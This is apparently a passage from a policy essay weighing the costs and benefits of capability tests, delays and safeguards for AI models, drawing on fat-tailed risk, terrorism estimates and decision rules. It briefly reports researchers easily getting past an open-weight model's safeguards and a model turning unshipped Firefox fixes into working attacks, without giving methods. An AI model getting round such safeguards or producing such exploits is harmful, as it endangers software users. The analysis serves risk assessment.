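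But finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A head start therefore helps most when companies can also distribute fixes quickly.

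A software company can fix a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine or getting DNA suppliers to screen their customers would probably take more than three months. A three-month lag could therefore help defenders much more against cyberattacks than against biological attacks.

### Testing open-weight models too

Testers can also examine the substitutes. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test leading open-weight models. In July 2026, CAISI judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 had probably been the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, though it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

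Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June, so CAISI's result could warn defenders but couldn't stop anyone from downloading the model. A test before release could prevent downloads if the developer acted on the result, and there is some sign that open-weight developers might. Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese developer had publicly done this before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Fasano and colleagues easily got past the model's protections, which suggests that the delay did more good than the safeguards.

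A test that delayed the leading open-weight model could be unusually valuable, because it would extend the useful life of the safeguards on every gated model of similar ability. The next-best open-weight model limits the length of that extension. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight models overall would have been between three and six months behind, depending on what other Chinese developers had released.

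### Attackers who don't switch

Some attackers may not know which open-weight model to use or how to get around its refusals, and others may give up after the first refusal. If attackers responsible for half the harm never switched and the rest took three months to switch, safeguards would avert 62.5 percent of a year's loss. With the safeguards on all year, the test in the example would then have a net benefit of $36 million instead of a net loss of $48 million.

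This could matter a lot in biology. In Righetti's estimates, people without biology doctorates account for nearly 90 percent of the risk that AI adds. Though they may lack laboratory experience, many of the science graduates among them would have studied computing or engineering and could probably run an open-weight model without trouble.

Price is unlikely to deter attackers from switching models. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models of similar ability.

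Events since the release of GLM-5.3 offer some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, with little public sign that much had changed. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert expected open models like these to accelerate attacks rather than transform them, because finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

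The quiet first month could mean that attackers were slow to switch, in which case safeguards on gated models remain useful after an open-weight model catches up, or that the added loss was small, in which case those safeguards never prevented much loss. The October disclosures don't show which explanation is right, because defenders were also using AI to look for flaws.

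## When a few extreme outcomes dominate the expected loss

The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about the harm the model adds if most of that harm would come from a once-in-a-century disaster. Expected loss is an average, and a short record gives a good estimate of an average only when no single event can outweigh all the others. An insurer who has paid for 10,000 car accidents knows roughly what the next 10,000 will cost. Losses from epidemics and terrorist attacks are harder to predict because they appear to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which very rare, large events make up much of the average.

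### How a power law works

The simplest fat-tailed distribution is a power law. For events that kill at least 100,000 people, it is

chance that an event kills more than x people = (100,000 ÷ x)^α

where α is the tail exponent. If α is 2, an event twice as deadly is four times as rare. If α is 1, it is twice as rare, and if α is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as rare.

The table uses invented figures for illustration. It assumes that no event can kill more than 8 billion people, about the world's population, and adjusts the formula slightly to fit that cap. It also assumes that releasing a dangerous model adds a one-in-1,000 chance of one such event, and values each life at $10 million.

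| Tail exponent | Median death toll | Average death toll | Added loss (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140,000 | 200,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.1 million | $11 billion |
| 0.5 | 400,000 | 28 million | $280 billion |

The median tolls differ by a factor of three, but the averages differ by a factor of 140. In the earlier example, where the model had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and safeguards cost $500 million, each exponent leads to a different decision. With an exponent of 2, the developer should skip the test, because the safeguards would not be worth their cost even if the test flagged the model. With an exponent of 1, the test has a net benefit of more than $140 million. With an exponent of 0.5, the developer should add the safeguards whatever the test shows.

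A moderate number of past events may not reveal which exponent is right. With an exponent of 0.5, events that kill more than a billion people account for about 65 percent of expected deaths, but only one event in 150 is that large. A record of 20 events has an 88 percent chance of containing none that large. Records without one would average about 10 million deaths per event, roughly a third of the true average.

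Estimating the exponent directly doesn't help much. If 20 events gave a best estimate of 1, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.5, and the average death toll could be anywhere from 300,000 to more than 12 million. For epidemics started by terrorists, there are no events to estimate from. Righetti's average death toll comes from natural epidemics, so applying it to engineered ones assumes they have a similar tail.

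### The chance of another 9/11

Conventional terrorism has a much longer record. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to ask whether an attack as large as 9/11 was a fluke. They removed 9/11 from the data, so the largest remaining attack was one that killed about 500 people. They then fitted a power law to the attacks that killed at least ten people and found a tail exponent of about 1.4.

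On that estimate, each deadly attack had about a one-in-37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the toll they used for 9/11 in New York. The chance that at least one attack in the record would be that large was therefore

1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 30 percent

Two other distributions with thinner tails fitted the data about as well and gave 19 and 11 percent. When Clauset and Woodard also estimated the power law's starting point from the data, the estimate rose to 35 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 18 to 67 percent. So 9/11 was not an outlier by the standards of the earlier record, but data on 13,000 attacks were not enough to estimate its probability to within a factor of three.

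The uncertainty grows with the size of the attack because the three distributions move further apart as the death toll rises. An attack that killed 100,000 people would be 36 times as deadly as the one in New York. The exponent also depends on which attacks the analyst counts. It was 0.93 for international attacks alone, which were about an eighth of the total. With an exponent of 1 or below, the average loss is infinite unless something caps the losses.

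Clauset and Woodard also forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021. If deadly attacks continued at the 2007 rate of about 2,000 a year, the chance of another attack as large as 9/11 was 19 to 46 percent. If they fell to 400 a year, it was 4 to 12 percent. Both forecasts assume that the process behind terrorism stays the same, which Clauset and Woodard say is unlikely over long periods.

One published response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), illustrates the problem with the assassinations of American presidents. A forecast made in 1864 from the historical record alone would have predicted that no president would be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were. A capable AI model in attackers' hands would be the kind of change that such a forecast can't anticipate.

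### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued from two ordinary assumptions in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about how likely the most extreme outcomes are can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. The paper is about climate change, but its list of comparable dangers includes biotechnology, pandemics and "runaway computer systems".

Money matters more to people who have less of it. Under a common assumption about how much people dislike risk, halving everyone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If consumption fell to 1 percent of its present level, an extra dollar would be 10,000 times as valuable.

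The second is that nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary. Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve. If economists knew the curve's width, they could treat a complete collapse as practically impossible. But they have to estimate the width from limited data, and it could always be much larger than they estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a distribution with a power-law tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the distribution a bell curve.

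The expected value of one guaranteed extra dollar in the future then depends on a race between two quantities. As disasters get worse, their probability shrinks like a power of their size, while the value of a dollar to the survivors grows exponentially. In symbols, it is proportional to

∫ e^(ηy) × y^(−(n + k)) dy

where y is the size of the disaster (the fall in the logarithm of consumption), η is the degree of risk aversion, n is the number of observations and k reflects what people knew beforehand. The exponential always wins in the end, so the integral is infinite. Taken literally, society should give up almost everything today to guarantee one extra dollar after a catastrophe.

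Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies. This level depends on how much society values its survival. His dismal theorem is that, with any finite amount of data, the expected value of the extra dollar grows without limit as the value society places on survival grows.

A simple case shows how much depends on that value. If p is the probability of a catastrophe that ends all life, and V is the value of survival as a multiple of present consumption, then with η equal to 2

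share of consumption worth paying to prevent it = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + p × V)

Weitzman's example sets p at 0.5 percent and V at 1,000, and the answer is 83 percent of consumption. But no experiment could show which V is right, and the answer would be 33 percent if V were 100, roughly the figure for an individual life, or 98 percent if V were 10,000.

### Objections to the theorem

One objection is that losses have a limit, so the infinity comes from the mathematics rather than the world. Weitzman accepts that any limit removes the infinity, but replies that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the limit. The power-law example has the same problem when the exponent is 0.5. Lowering the cap from 8 billion deaths to 80 million cuts the average from 28 million to 2.8 million. When the exponent is 2, the same change barely affects the average.

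Willingness to pay also has a limit, because society can't spend more than it has. The formula above never exceeds 100 percent of consumption, however large V becomes. A fat tail therefore doesn't justify unlimited spending, but a range of 33 to 98 percent is little help in setting a budget.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman (2011), in a later reply to critics, cared much more about the basic ideas than about the technical model. Corey Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities governments should consider when making decisions.

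Weitzman doesn't apply the theorem to every frightening risk. Astronomers know a good deal about how often large asteroids strike, so the tail of that risk is fairly well understood. Losses are limited when a disaster can affect only a small part of what society has. By this standard, the theorem doesn't cover ransomware attacks on small companies but might cover an engineered pandemic.

Decisions are also hard to analyze when both options have fat-tailed losses. Weitzman asks how to compare the worst outcomes of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as geoengineering. Similarly, withholding an AI model might prevent someone from using it to start a pandemic, or it might delay a vaccine for a pandemic that would have happened anyway. If an analyst gives only one of these possibilities an extreme tail, that assumption effectively determines the result.

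### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Even if the probabilities were known, assessing each catastrophe separately could give the wrong answer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two future disasters that would each halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up a share of its present and future consumption.

If only one disaster threatened, preventing it would be worth 33 percent of consumption. When both threaten, preventing one is worth 40 percent, because the other would leave people poorer and make what they still have more valuable. But preventing both is worth only 60 percent, less than the 80 percent obtained by adding the two values. Suppose each disaster costs 35 percent to prevent. Each passes its own cost-benefit test, yet society does best by preventing just one, because preventing the second is then worth only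 33 percent of what remains, less than the cost.

Starting with the best project and working down the list can fail too. In another example, preventing one disaster is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Preventing each of two smaller disasters is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, and preventing all three would be better than preventing only that one. But the best choice is to prevent the two smaller disasters and accept the risk of the first.

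Martin and Pindyck also compare seven real dangers, using inputs they describe as speculative. They assume that eliminating one of these, bioterrorism, would cost 3 percent of consumption. With moderate risk aversion, society should prevent five of the seven, including bioterrorism. With higher risk aversion, the value of eliminating bioterrorism rises from 4.7 to 7.9 percent of consumption, but society should no longer eliminate it because preventing the less likely but more destructive climate catastrophe becomes more valuable.

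For a single AI test, this interaction hardly matters on the cost side. Martin and Pindyck show that the usual rule works when projects are few and small compared with the economy, and even $500 million of safeguards is tiny by that standard. The interaction matters more for a government considering a programme against pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear terrorism, because the combined cost could noticeably reduce consumption.

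The benefit of eliminating one catastrophic risk also depends on what other risks exist. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) estimates that eliminating the risk of major pandemics would be worth more than 10 percent of annual consumption. A good part of that value comes from the background risk of severe recessions, so an analyst who studied pandemics in isolation would underestimate it.

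### The price of a billion lives

The calculations so far multiply deaths by the value of a statistical life, which is based on small risks to individuals. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, or about 700 years of the world's current output. Martin and Pindyck point out that this value is a local measure, so it can't show what people would pay to avoid near-certain death. Applying it to a country's whole population can easily give a total larger than everything the country will produce in 40 years.

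They keep large losses on a sensible scale by finding the fall in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as the deaths. They value a life at seven times lifetime consumption. Multiplying by seven would equate the deaths of 5 percent of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu in Europe and the United States, with a 35 percent fall in consumption. Their method gives 26 percent with moderate risk aversion. For the deaths of 20 percent of the population, multiplication gives an impossible 140 percent, while their method gives 58 percent.

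This is a smaller problem for testing than it first appears, because a tiny chance of an enormous disaster is still a small risk to each person. In the power-law example with an exponent of 0.5, the model adds about 3.5 in a million to each person's chance of dying, and the $280 billion expected loss comes to about $35 a person. People regularly decide whether to accept risks of that size, although $35 means much more to someone in a poor country.

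Multiplying the number of deaths by a standard value per life leaves out any loss beyond the individual deaths. It makes a disaster that kills 8 billion people 8,000 times as bad as one that kills a million. Many people would think it far worse than that, because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Martin and Pindyck say they have nothing new to add on how to value human existence. An analyst who uses the standard value has taken a position on that question, perhaps without noticing, and the position makes the largest losses look smaller.

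### Is the method at fault?

Some critics say that risk analysis breaks down when a huge loss has a tiny probability. Mueller and Stewart respond that the method is sound and the problem is how people use the results. They quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who observes that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. For example, a nuclear power plant might melt down, but a country without one might run out of power and collapse into anarchy. Mueller and Stewart recommend weighing the whole range of threats.

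They are right that multiplying a loss by its probability still works when the loss is large and the probability is small. The defence also holds well for most of the attacks they study. Thousands of bombings are on record, so an official who plans for a catastrophe every year is misusing good information.

It is less convincing for losses without precedent, because the information itself is missing. Weighing the whole spectrum also doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of the worst cases. With a tail exponent of 0.5, an analyst who weighted every event by its probability would still find that most of the expected deaths came from events that killed more than a billion people. The nuclear attacks in the 2011 audit could also reverse its verdict.

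Mueller and Stewart also argue that anyone who predicts a sharp break with the historical record should explain why it would happen. They recall that in 1996 the terrorism scholar Walter Laqueur thought some terrorist groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. When they wrote, fifteen years later, this hadn't happened. Weitzman instead puts the burden of proof on analysts who leave out the tail.

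Mueller and Stewart's demand seems reasonable for AI, and researchers can partly meet it. The proposed reason for a break is that models would let many more people do what only experts can do now, which laboratory trials can test. The 2025 trial found no significant benefit to novices, which is evidence against the models of that time causing a sudden break. But a trial measures how many people could start an epidemic, not how deadly it would be, so the tail exponent remains as uncertain as before.

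Mueller and Stewart advise matching the spending to the threat. Following that advice, a developer shouldn't count the expected loss from the whole tail as a benefit of safeguards that would prevent only part of it. Suppose a filter stops most amateurs but few of the skilled groups that could cause the worst epidemics. If it removed 80 percent of the loss from events that kill up to a billion people but only 10 percent of the loss from larger ones, then with an exponent of 0.5 it would remove about 35 percent of the total. A developer who had tested the filter only on amateurs, and assumed 80 percent throughout, would overestimate its benefit by more than a factor of two.

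## When the attack probability is a guess

Break-even analysis helps an official who can say whether the true probability is above or below the break-even point. That judgment was easy in the case of air marshals, because there would have to be more than two attempted hijackings a year for the marshals to be worth their cost. It may be impossible to make for an epidemic that someone starts with the help of an AI model.

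With losses this large, a cheap test will almost always pass. Suppose a testing programme costs $2 million a year and removes 20 percent of the risk of an epidemic that would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion, so

break-even probability = $2 million ÷ ($10 trillion × 0.2) = one in a million a year

Adding $50 million for delayed releases raises the break-even probability only to about one in 38,000. Few people could confidently say that the true probability is lower. But much worse measures would pass too. If the developer spent the $2 million on posters asking biologists to report suspicious colleagues, and the posters removed a tenth of a percent of the risk, they would break even at an annual attack probability of one in 5,000. Righetti puts the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at about one in 670 even without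 AI help. The posters would therefore pass, but the standard is so easy to meet that passing is very little evidence that they are a good idea.

Break-even analysis can still rank the two measures because both reduce the same risk, so the probability of an attack cancels out. For the same money, the test removes 200 times as much risk as the posters. The probability wouldn't cancel out if one measure prevented epidemics and the other prevented power cuts.

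Whether an expensive measure is worth its cost can depend on the probability of an attack. A programme that cost $20 billion a year and halved the risk of the same epidemic would break even if the epidemic's probability without the programme were 0.4 percent a year. Righetti's 90 percent range for a world with substantial AI help is 0.15 to 13 percent. The programme would lose $12.5 billion a year at the bottom of that range and gain $630 billion a year at the top. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate gave a narrower range of 0.1 to 3.3 percent, which also includes the break-even point.

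The mean probability is enough for someone who cares only about expected value, because net benefit rises in proportion to the probability. Righetti's median is about 1 percent. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, with a long tail of high values, the mean is between 2 and 3.5 percent, and the programme's benefits comfortably exceed its costs. However, the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, where there is the least evidence.

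### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

The debate over nuclear terrorism shows how far apart two such estimates can be. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumes that two terrorist groups are capable of getting a bomb and that each has a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in any year. A group might steal the material from outside a facility, recruit an insider, buy on the black market or persuade a state to help. Averaged over these routes, an attempt has a 20 percent chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one. The group then has a 40 percent chance of ending up with a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. So

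chance of success per attempt = 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 5.6 percent

With 0.6 attempts a year, the probability of an attack comes to 3.4 percent a year, or 29 percent over a decade. Bunn puts the loss from one attack at $4 trillion.

In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology), Mueller lists 20 barriers that terrorists would have to overcome, from corrupting insiders to keeping a team of skilled machinists secret for months. If they had a 50 percent chance of overcoming each barrier, which Mueller considers very generous, they would succeed less than once in a million attempts, or less than once in three billion if the chance were one in three.

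Mueller's figures are per attempt, while Bunn's headline figures are per year or per decade. To compare them, the table applies Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year and $4 trillion loss to both.

| Estimate | Chance per attempt | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn | 5.6% | 3.4% | $136 billion |
| Mueller, 50% at each barrier | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.7 million | $2.3 million |
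| Mueller, one in three at each barrier | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 5.8 billion | $700 |

Suppose a programme to secure nuclear material costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk. It breaks even if the chance of an attack is 0.25 percent a year. Bunn's estimate is about 14 times that, and Mueller's higher estimate is about 4,000 times lower. Bunn points out that even a 1 percent chance per decade would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year, but that would justify spending only $400 million a year on this programme.

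The two models differ less than their results do. Mueller's 20 barriers would reproduce Bunn's 5.6 percent if terrorists had an 87 percent chance of getting past each one, so the dispute is over whether that chance should be 87, 50 or 33 percent. Mueller's result also depends on how finely he divides the task. Ten barriers at 50 percent would give a chance of about one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. And a group that has got past ten barriers is probably unusually capable, so its chance at the eleventh should be higher than average.

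Bunn's inputs also have little evidence behind them. Three to six known attempts in 15 years would suggest that each group had a 10 to 20 percent chance of trying in a given year. Bunn uses 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, note that Bunn's black-market figures are based on two groups, neither of which managed to buy the material.

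Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", one with so little relevant data that no analyst can meaningfully give it a probability. They would use models only to organise people's thinking and to find out where experts disagree. That seems right about the totals, but a little too strict about comparisons between policies. In one of Bunn's examples, better counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40 percent. This removes about half the risk whether the starting point is Bunn's estimate or Mueller's. (Bunn reports a larger effect, a fall from 29 to 9.4 percent over ten years, but the calculation appears to use the yearly probability where it needs the probability per attempt. The corrected figure is about 15 percent.)

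A Johns Hopkins APL review of expert estimates (2024) quotes a study in which the high end of one range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the low end. The study recommends looking for conclusions that don't depend much on particular values. Several methods are designed to find such conclusions or to avoid needing the attack probability.

### Writing scenarios for underwriters

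Nobody can assign a probability to a harm that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main weakness of current AI risk analysis. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues want one group of people to write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. An agency would then add the results to what it knows from real events, publish the new total and commission another scenario.

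Their template is an exercise that the US government's terrorism insurance programme already runs. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and some radioactive caesium. It specified the wind direction and the neighbourhoods under the plume. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

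Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by skipping the exercise. If the imagined catastrophes happen at a rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, and the analyst would have noticed a share π of them anyway, then

underestimate of expected loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, suppose the imagined catastrophes would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $1 trillion each. If the analyst would have noticed 30 percent of them, the estimate is too low by $700 million a year. The agency should keep commissioning scenarios as long as the next one is worth more than it costs to write and underwrite.

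It is a good idea to have a writer create the scenario and an underwriter judge its likelihood, because the writer has reason to make the story frightening and the underwriter can then say that it is very unlikely. Scenarios can also show where someone could have stopped the attack. They could be particularly useful for AI testing, since testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined.

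The method still needs a probability, but insurers in the terrorism exercise mainly estimate losses, which is easier. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, but nobody can check this without real catastrophes. The scenarios' detail is also a problem, because a bomb on that corner at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriter has to decide which wider class of attacks it stands for. If two scenarios stand for overlapping classes, the agency will count some of the risk twice.

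Some underwriters may refuse to name a price. According to NDU Press (2018), the investor Warren Buffett thought nuclear terrorism was virtually inevitable and barred his reinsurance companies from insuring against it.

### Ranking attacks by difficulty

Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US government, developed a method that replaces the probability of an attack with its difficulty. Wyss (2011) argues in *Risk-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis* that attack probabilities are highly uncertain and change quickly because they depend on what attackers want and what else they could do. Difficulty changes more slowly and is closer to what attackers consider when they plan.

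The analyst rates an attack on 13 dimensions, such as the number of participants, their training, their tools, their need for insiders and the complexity of the operation. Each dimension has five levels, worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 points. Level 1 is within reach of the general public, level 3 takes something like an organised criminal or terrorist group, and level 5 usually takes a state. The analyst then adds up the 13 scores.

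| Example | Difficulty score |
|---|---|
| Oklahoma City truck bomb | 21 |
| Theft of personal data from a company with reasonable cyber defences | 43 |
| Sabotage at a temporary high-security site | 157 |

The analyst then plots each attack's difficulty against its consequences and starts with the attacks that are both easy and severe. Making a hard attack harder may achieve nothing if attackers can do as much damage with an easier one.

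Capability tests measure something very similar. A laboratory trial with novices measures how much training a person needs with a model's help. If an attack scored 70 points, 27 of them for training, and a model reduced the training needed from level 4 to level 2, the score would fall to 46. Developers' capability thresholds also partly describe difficulty, since a typical one refers to people with basic technical backgrounds. Sandia's method would add the other 12 dimensions, most of which a test of biological knowledge doesn't measure.

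Adding the scores can hide a bottleneck. An attack at level 5 for training and level 1 for everything else would score 93, well below the sabotage example, which never goes above level 4. But if only a few people in the world have the training, the lower-scoring attack may be the harder one. A model that supplied that training would then matter far more than the change in the total suggests.

A developer also can't use the method to decide how much to spend. It can show that one attack deserves attention before another, but not whether either justifies spending $2 million. An easy, devastating attack that nobody wants to carry out would rank at the top. Wyss partly addresses this by asking whether attackers have better alternatives, but that brings back some guesswork about their intentions.

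### Fixing the acceptable risk in advance

A regulator could instead start by deciding how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes limits on the probability and severity of harm. One such limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Analysts would then trace how a model's capabilities could lead to that harm, find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make that the capability threshold. Developers would still test for capabilities, but the thresholds would be based on an explicit limit on risk.

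As with capability thresholds, setting the limit in advance leaves less room for argument afterwards. A common limit would also keep a developer from accidentally being much stricter about one danger than another. But companies would have a reason to produce low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates too unreliable to base a decision on alone. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

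Analysts face the unknown attack probability again when they convert a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates that this chance rises by about 0.9 points when AI gives substantial help, including a 10-point increase in the share of science graduates who can make a virus. If the risk grew in proportion to that increase, the capability threshold would be an increase of about 1 point. The largest trial so far, with 153 novices, had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect five times that size. If Righetti's estimate were ten times too high, the capability threshold would be about 11 points, and the same trial would probably have detected an effect that large.

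Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Many use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable regardless of cost. A company whose risk falls between the two must keep reducing it until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which still requires comparing costs and benefits.

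### Choosing without a single probability

Decision theorists have rules for people who can list the possibilities but not their probabilities. The best known is maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Another, minimax regret, compares each option with the best choice for each set of circumstances and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The earlier example shows how the rules differ. In it, safeguards cost $500 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them adds $10 billion of expected loss. The table gives the expected cost of three policies without fixing the probability that the model is dangerous.

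| Policy | 0.1% chance | 5% chance | 20% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | $10 million | $500 million | $2,000 million | $1,100 million |
| Test, and add safeguards after a flag | $98 million | $380 million | $1,244 million | $344 million |
| Safeguards on every model | $502 million | $600 million | $900 million | $492 million |

An analyst using maximin would compare the policies only in the 20 percent column and put safeguards on every model. One using minimax regret would choose the test, which is never the worst policy and never very far from the best. But that choice depends on the upper end of the analyst's range. If the chance of danger could be 30 percent, the largest regret for the test would rise to $720 million, and minimax regret would also favor safeguards. An analyst can apply either rule without a probability but must still decide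 which possibilities are serious enough to include, and people who disagree about the probability will probably disagree about that too.

Maximin is even stricter when applied to actual outcomes instead of expected costs. A dangerous model might pass the test and safeguards might fail, so maximin implies that the developer should never release anything. But withholding a model could also end badly, as in the earlier example of a delayed vaccine, and maximin provides no way to judge which outcome is more plausible.

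Robust decision making, the method climate planners use, requires less precision about the probability. Analysts run each policy through many possible futures, find the conditions under which it does badly, and look for changes that would make it fail less often. In this example, the test stays within $300 million of the best policy as long as the chance of danger is below about 19 percent, and safeguards on every model do so whenever it is above about 3 percent. The developer therefore only has to know whether the probability could plausibly be above 19 percent or below 3 percent, which may still be hard but is much easier than estimating the probability itself.

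A full analysis would also vary the loss, the test's sensitivity and the cost of safeguards, and might show that no policy performs acceptably in every case. Someone would then have to decide which failures to risk, which is difficult without some idea of how likely they are. The $300 million margin is also a choice, and a tighter margin would shrink both ranges.

### Whether precaution is another form of probability neglect

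Mueller and Stewart accused homeland security officials of ignoring how unlikely an attack is, and maximin does this by design. Carpenter and colleagues similarly warn that an exercise that can produce an imaginary end of the world shouldn't automatically lead to the strictest regulation.

In *Hardly Existential*, Mueller and Stewart (2010) call the risk from terrorism acceptable by regulators' usual standards. Mueller argues in his article on nuclear weapons that some probabilities are low enough to ignore even when the event would be catastrophic. Britain could kill millions of Americans with its submarine missiles at any time, and almost nobody in the United States worries about it.

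The example of British missiles may support the other side. Americans ignore those missiles because they know a great deal about Britain, and nobody knows nearly as much about what a few malicious people would do with a highly capable AI model. Bunn makes a similar reply about nuclear terrorism, where the uncertainty includes the possibility that someone is already planning a theft. A low estimate is reassuring only when good evidence supports it, and an analyst may have written down a low number for lack of any evidence.

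Someone who gives Mueller a 99 percent chance of being right about nuclear terrorism and Bunn a 1 percent chance would put the annual probability of an attack at about one in 3,000 and the expected loss at about $1.4 billion a year. Nearly all of that loss comes from the 1 percent chance that Bunn is right, so using one in a million or one in three billion for Mueller's figure barely changes the total.

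Sceptics fairly respond that the same arithmetic would assign a large expected loss to almost any frightening story. Anyone can invent a catastrophe and claim it has a 1 percent chance of being real, so the estimate needs independent evidence. Bunn can point to groups that tried to get nuclear material and to research reactors protected by little more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. For an AI model, capability tests could provide some of that evidence.

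## Which evaluations repay their cost

Suppose a dangerous model would add $100 billion in losses a year, roughly what Righetti estimates for biological attacks, and a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. The expected loss is then $5 billion a year. Dividing the price of a test by that loss gives the share of the loss that the test must prevent to break even.

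The table illustrates this calculation for three real tests and a two-week delay. It also shows the results if attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model after three months, and if the added loss is a hundred times smaller.

| Expense | Cost | $100 billion a year | $100 billion a year, substitute after three months | $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million | 0.008% | 0.03% | 0.8% |
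| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | 0.04% | 0.15% | 4% |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | 0.06% | 0.23% | 6% |
| Two-week delay | $150 million | 3% | 12% | 300% |

If safeguards remove 80 percent of the added loss, the trial breaks even in the $100 billion column when it has a one-in-2,100 chance of putting safeguards on a dangerous model that would otherwise have had none. In the earlier worked example, a test and the safeguards it triggered removed 45 percent of the loss, so all three tests repay their cost in every column. The delay repays its cost in two columns but not with the smaller loss, where it would have to remove three times the total loss to break even.

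### Adding false alarms and the cost of safeguards

The break-even table omits the cost of safeguards and the chance that a test flags a harmless model. The next illustration includes both, using the other values from the worked example: the test catches 70 percent of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of harmless ones, the developer acts on 80 percent of results, and safeguards cost $500 million.

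| Added loss | Better policy without a test | Value of the test before its own cost and any delay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Safeguards on every model | Nothing |
| $25 billion ($100 billion a year for three months) | Safeguards on every model | $108 million |
| $10 billion | Release without safeguards | $172 million |
| $1 billion | Release without safeguards | Nothing |

If the added loss is $100 billion, the developer should keep the safeguards on even if the model passes. If it is $1 billion, the developer should leave them off even if the model is flagged, because they would then avert only about $215 million of expected loss. The test result doesn't change what the developer should do in either case, so even a $0.4 million benchmark is a waste of money for this decision. The $150 million delay is worth its cost only when the added loss is $10 billion, and then only barely.

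The three-month substitute raised every figure in the break-even table, but it also makes the test worth more. With less at stake, a developer can justify dropping the safeguards after a pass. This assumes that the developer would otherwise pay for safeguards all year. If it would drop them anyway once the substitute arrived, they would be cheap enough to put on every model, and the test would again be worth nothing.

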